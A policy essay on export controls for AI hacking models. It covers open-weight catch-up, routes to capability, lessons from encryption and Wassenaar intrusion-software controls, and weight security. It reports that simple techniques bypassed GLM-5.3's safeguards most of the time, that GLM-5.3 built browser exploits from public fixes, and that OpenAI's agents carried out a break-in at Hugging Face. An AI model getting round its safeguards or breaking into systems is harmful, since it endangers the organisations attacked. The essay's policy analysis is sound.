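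The most capable closed models are still ahead of open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro could not break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has solved. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it fix 100 of them a month. Without an export control, the developer's own vetting and filters keep attackers out for three months. A perfect control keeps them out until an open-weight model catches up. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a control's benefit depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

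| Months until an open-weight model catches up | Flaws fixed first, no control | With a control, all defenders keep access | With a control, foreign defenders lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 400 | 240 |
| 5 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| 7 | 300 | 700 | 420 |
| 10 | 300 | 1,000 | 600 |

If all defenders keep access, the control adds 400 fixes at a seven-month gap but only 100 at a four-month gap. The last column assumes that locking out foreign defenders slows the work to 60 fixes a month. At that rate, the control breaks even at a five-month gap and results in fewer fixes than no control at four months. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months, so at the slower rate the control could either increase or reduce the number of fixes.

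At the shorter gaps, faster repair would help more than an export control. If defenders fixed 200 flaws a month with no control, they would fix 600 in the first three months, more than a perfect control achieves at a gap of four or five months.

The calculation assumes that a fix protects people as soon as somebody writes it, but attackers may be able to exploit the flaw before the fix reaches users. Mozilla publishes the code of many Firefox fixes before it ships them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing, worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws and built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. The researchers attacked six recent Firefox releases this way. A head start is worth much less if defenders use it to write fixes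 that don't reach users for weeks.

### Six routes to the same capability

An adversary can get a capable hacking model in several ways, and a licence requirement applies to only some of them.

| Route | Does a licence rule bind? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the weights | Yes, if Commerce requires a licence | Security conditions for data centres abroad |
| Using a hosted model through a false identity or a reseller | Partly, because the provider may not know who the user is | Customer checks, monitoring, duties on resellers |
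| Stealing the weights | No | Protection of the weights |
| Training a rival on a model's answers | Barely | Limits on bulk use, shared warnings between developers |
| Developing a model independently | No | Chip controls |
| Downloading an open-weight model | No | Restraint before release, faster patching |

Export controls work best at stopping adversaries from buying model weights, because the seller is an identifiable company that would face prosecution. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell the weights of their strongest models, so the controls would prevent few purchases. They would matter more when a developer wants to run a model in a foreign data centre to be closer to its customers. The government could then make the export licence depend on how well the site protects the weights.

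Hosted access is harder to control because an adversary can lie about who it is. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already bar customers in China, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. A licence rule would have made it illegal to serve that group knowingly, but Anthropic did not know whom it was serving. Such a rule helps only if it gives providers a reason to check customers more carefully.

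Export licensing does not stop theft. Theft is also the most damaging route, because a single success would end the delay in every column of the example above, however well the government had policed ordinary customers.

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. Those answers are mostly ordinary text or code that an exporter can send abroad without a licence, so controls on weights do not cover them. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum that says unauthorised distillation does not reproduce the original's full performance. He argues that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

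The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation also explains uneven results like Kimi K3's. A model that learns from finished answers may pick up common techniques without learning to recover when a long exploit goes wrong. But outsiders can't tell from test scores how Moonshot trained the model. Stopping distillation would at most slow Chinese developers, because they have other ways to improve their models.

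Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. That method needs computers and tasks with checkable answers, but no American model. Z.ai says it started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made every improvement in post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model. The company says the model's hacking ability grew faster than it had expected.

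Z.ai did this while under American export restrictions. The Commerce Department put the company, then known as Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025. By July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion, about ten times its value at its initial public offering, according to CAISI (2026). *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights, so a control that stopped one of them would still leave at least six.

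American law has almost no power over a Chinese company that publishes its own model weights. In June, four members of Congress asked Commerce whether open-weight models could do what Anthropic's could. At the time they mostly could not, since GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos 5. By November they could, at least for attacks on small company networks.

Developers can still choose to hold a model back. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners early access. Baptista and Chen report that the company also screened risky requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in tests by Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic competes with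 Z.ai, but AISI has found similar results with other open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks.

### What happened to encryption controls

The United States has tried before to keep widely useful software from adversaries. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in eight days by using idle computers to try possible values.

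In the 1990s, people abroad could already get stronger encryption than American companies were allowed to export. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program for encrypting email, had been spreading over the internet since 1991. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that the controls cost them sales without improving security. In January 2000, the government relented and let them export most retail encryption products after a one-time technical review of each.

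Lawsuits added to the pressure to relax export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 and ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, won a ruling in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

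Neither case produced a final judgment against the controls, and the second ruling came after the government had relaxed them. Courts have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than Bernstein's program did, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers as a programmer can by reading source code. But researchers do study published weights, and a court might protect publication for that reason. This question would arise mainly if the government tried to stop an American developer from releasing an open-weight model, and would matter much less to a company that keeps its weights secret and objects to losing foreign customers.

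The commercial lesson of the 1990s encryption controls applies to AI better than the legal one. A control loses most of its purpose once foreign buyers can get a comparable product elsewhere, and Chinese developers now supply one within months. Weak export versions also did lasting damage. In 2015, long after the 1990s limits had ended, researchers found that attackers could force many websites to use encryption weakened to meet them. Similarly, a rule that left foreign software makers with weaker tools for finding flaws would leave flaws in products that Americans use.

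But closed weights are much easier to contain than encryption was. A good programmer could write strong encryption from a textbook, while nobody can rebuild Mythos 5 from a published paper, because training such a model takes a great deal of computing power and expertise. Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, whereas a hacking model can protect its users or help them attack others. The government's failure to contain encryption turned out well for most people, but that is no reason to expect the same if it fails to contain hacking models.

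### The attempt to control intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export control lists. In December 2013 it added controls related to "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to extract data or take control. Members were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and direct intrusion software, and the technology used to develop it, but not the software itself.

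Defenders also need the technology that these controls cover. A researcher who explains to a foreign software maker how a flaw works, and includes an exploit to prove it, may be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed American rules that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It received more than 250 comments, most critical. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences, some just to discuss flaws with its own engineers abroad. That autumn HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because it could not be sure of complying with Japan's version of the rules.

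Commerce dropped the draft and asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The United States applied its own version in March 2022, with a broad exception for most destinations.

Drafters of an AI rule can copy those exemptions from the start instead of adding them four years later, but the exemptions work less well for a model than for an email. A researcher who emails a report knows why she is sending it, while a provider that hosts a model may be unable to tell defenders' requests from attackers'. An exemption based on purpose therefore needs some way to check the user's purpose.

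The pace of AI progress is also a problem. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if states took two years to agree on a threshold, models would by then complete tasks about 34 times as long as when the talks began. Wassenaar members also decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block a new entry. China is outside the group.

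Export controls are easier to apply to AI than to spyware in one respect. Spyware comes from many small companies that can move to a friendlier country, while only a few companies train the strongest closed models, and the American ones cannot easily move their data centres. The government would have to supervise perhaps half a dozen exporters.

### The case for controls

Closed weights are worth guarding because there are few copies and each one is powerful. A licence rule gives a developer a clear legal reason to refuse a foreign buyer, an investor or a government that wants a copy. It can also set security conditions that must be met before the weights leave the country. The rule would do little harm to ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

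Delay has also helped defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that selected defenders used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though many were still unfixed when GLM-5.3 arrived.

The delay may matter most for the abilities that open models still lack. An attacker who can break into a neglected office network for $42 may be unable to breach a bank or a power company. If good standard practice no longer stops most AI-assisted attacks once an Astra-level model is freely available, a few extra months would be very valuable to organisations that cannot replace old equipment quickly.

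Chinese developers also face limits. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, says that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast data that a competitive frontier model needs. If he is right, the gap between American and Chinese models could widen again as training becomes more expensive, making controls on American models more valuable. So far in 2026, the evidence on hacking suggests that the gap is holding steady.

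### The case against controls

A broad control can hurt the people it is meant to protect. The June order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency from Mythos 5, and for two weeks American defenders couldn't use it either. Allied companies also write much of the software that Americans run, so when a German or Japanese maintainer loses access, flaws in American networks go unfixed.

Foreign users who lose access to an American model can turn to a Chinese one, and lower prices already give them a reason to. AISI found that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A hospital that has rebuilt its security tools around a Chinese model may not switch back when Washington lifts an order.

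Safeguards can have the same effect as an export control. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, American models declined to help, according to Axios, so the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Part of Z.ai's sales pitch is that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them.

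The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a disagreement about how widely that argument applies. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and hospitals can't adapt that fast. Both have a point, but their points apply to different defenders. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up an open model during an attack, and most hospitals don't have such staff.

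A narrow rule that guards model weights could keep most of the benefit of export controls while avoiding most of the harm, which comes from restricting use. It would require a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad, with advance approval for allied countries if the receiving site met a security standard. It would not restrict ordinary hosted access. The rule would not stop Kimi K3.1 Pro or its successors.

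### Customer checks, guarded weights and chips

For hosted models, customer checks reach adversaries that a licence rule misses, because the provider has to find out who the customer is. In January 2024 Commerce proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, but it had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office. A similar duty for AI developers could be limited to customers who want reduced safeguards or use a model at very high volume. It could also require resellers to identify their own customers. Reddie favours combining such checks with monitoring, technical safeguards and government oversight, arguing that no single layer will be perfect.

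Protecting the weights deserves at least as much attention as licensing them. In 2024 RAND researchers described five levels of protection. The highest is meant to withstand the best-resourced state hackers, and the researchers expected developers to need government help to reach it. One measure that is simple in principle is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. The weights of a large model can take up two terabytes, so copying them out at one gigabyte an hour would take 83 days, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. They do not protect against every thief, especially one who works for the company, but they place no burden on foreign customers.

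Chip controls are the only one of these measures that slows independent development. They affect how large a model a Chinese company can train and how many copies anyone can run at once. But their effect builds over years, and Z.ai's progress after January 2025 suggests that a capable developer can work around a shortage for some time. The controls also cannot prevent small-scale use. At $42 per successful attack, a hundred would cost a criminal group $4,200, and the group would not need to own any advanced chips.

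### The Pall Mall Process

Governments have also tried to agree on rules for companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools, through the Pall Mall Process that Britain and France started in 2024. States that join its code of practice promise to use such tools lawfully, supervise their own agencies and discourage irresponsible sellers. *Policy Pulse* reports that 27 governments have signed, and that the next step is a set of guidelines for the industry.

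The code is voluntary and was not written for general-purpose models. A spyware company sells a finished tool to a few government customers, while an AI developer sells a service that millions of people use mostly for other things. The closest match to a spyware sale is a developer offering a police force or intelligence agency a hacking model with reduced safeguards. For that case, the industry guidelines could set out what the developer should check about the agency, what records to keep and when to cut off access.

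The Pall Mall Process cannot stop a hostile intelligence service from building its own model or downloading one. Its advantage over an American licence is that allied governments help write the rules. If they agreed on common customer checks, a defender approved in one country could use a restricted model in another without waiting for a decision in Washington. The drafters still have to separate security research from the sale of intrusion tools, which took the Wassenaar Arrangement's members four years.
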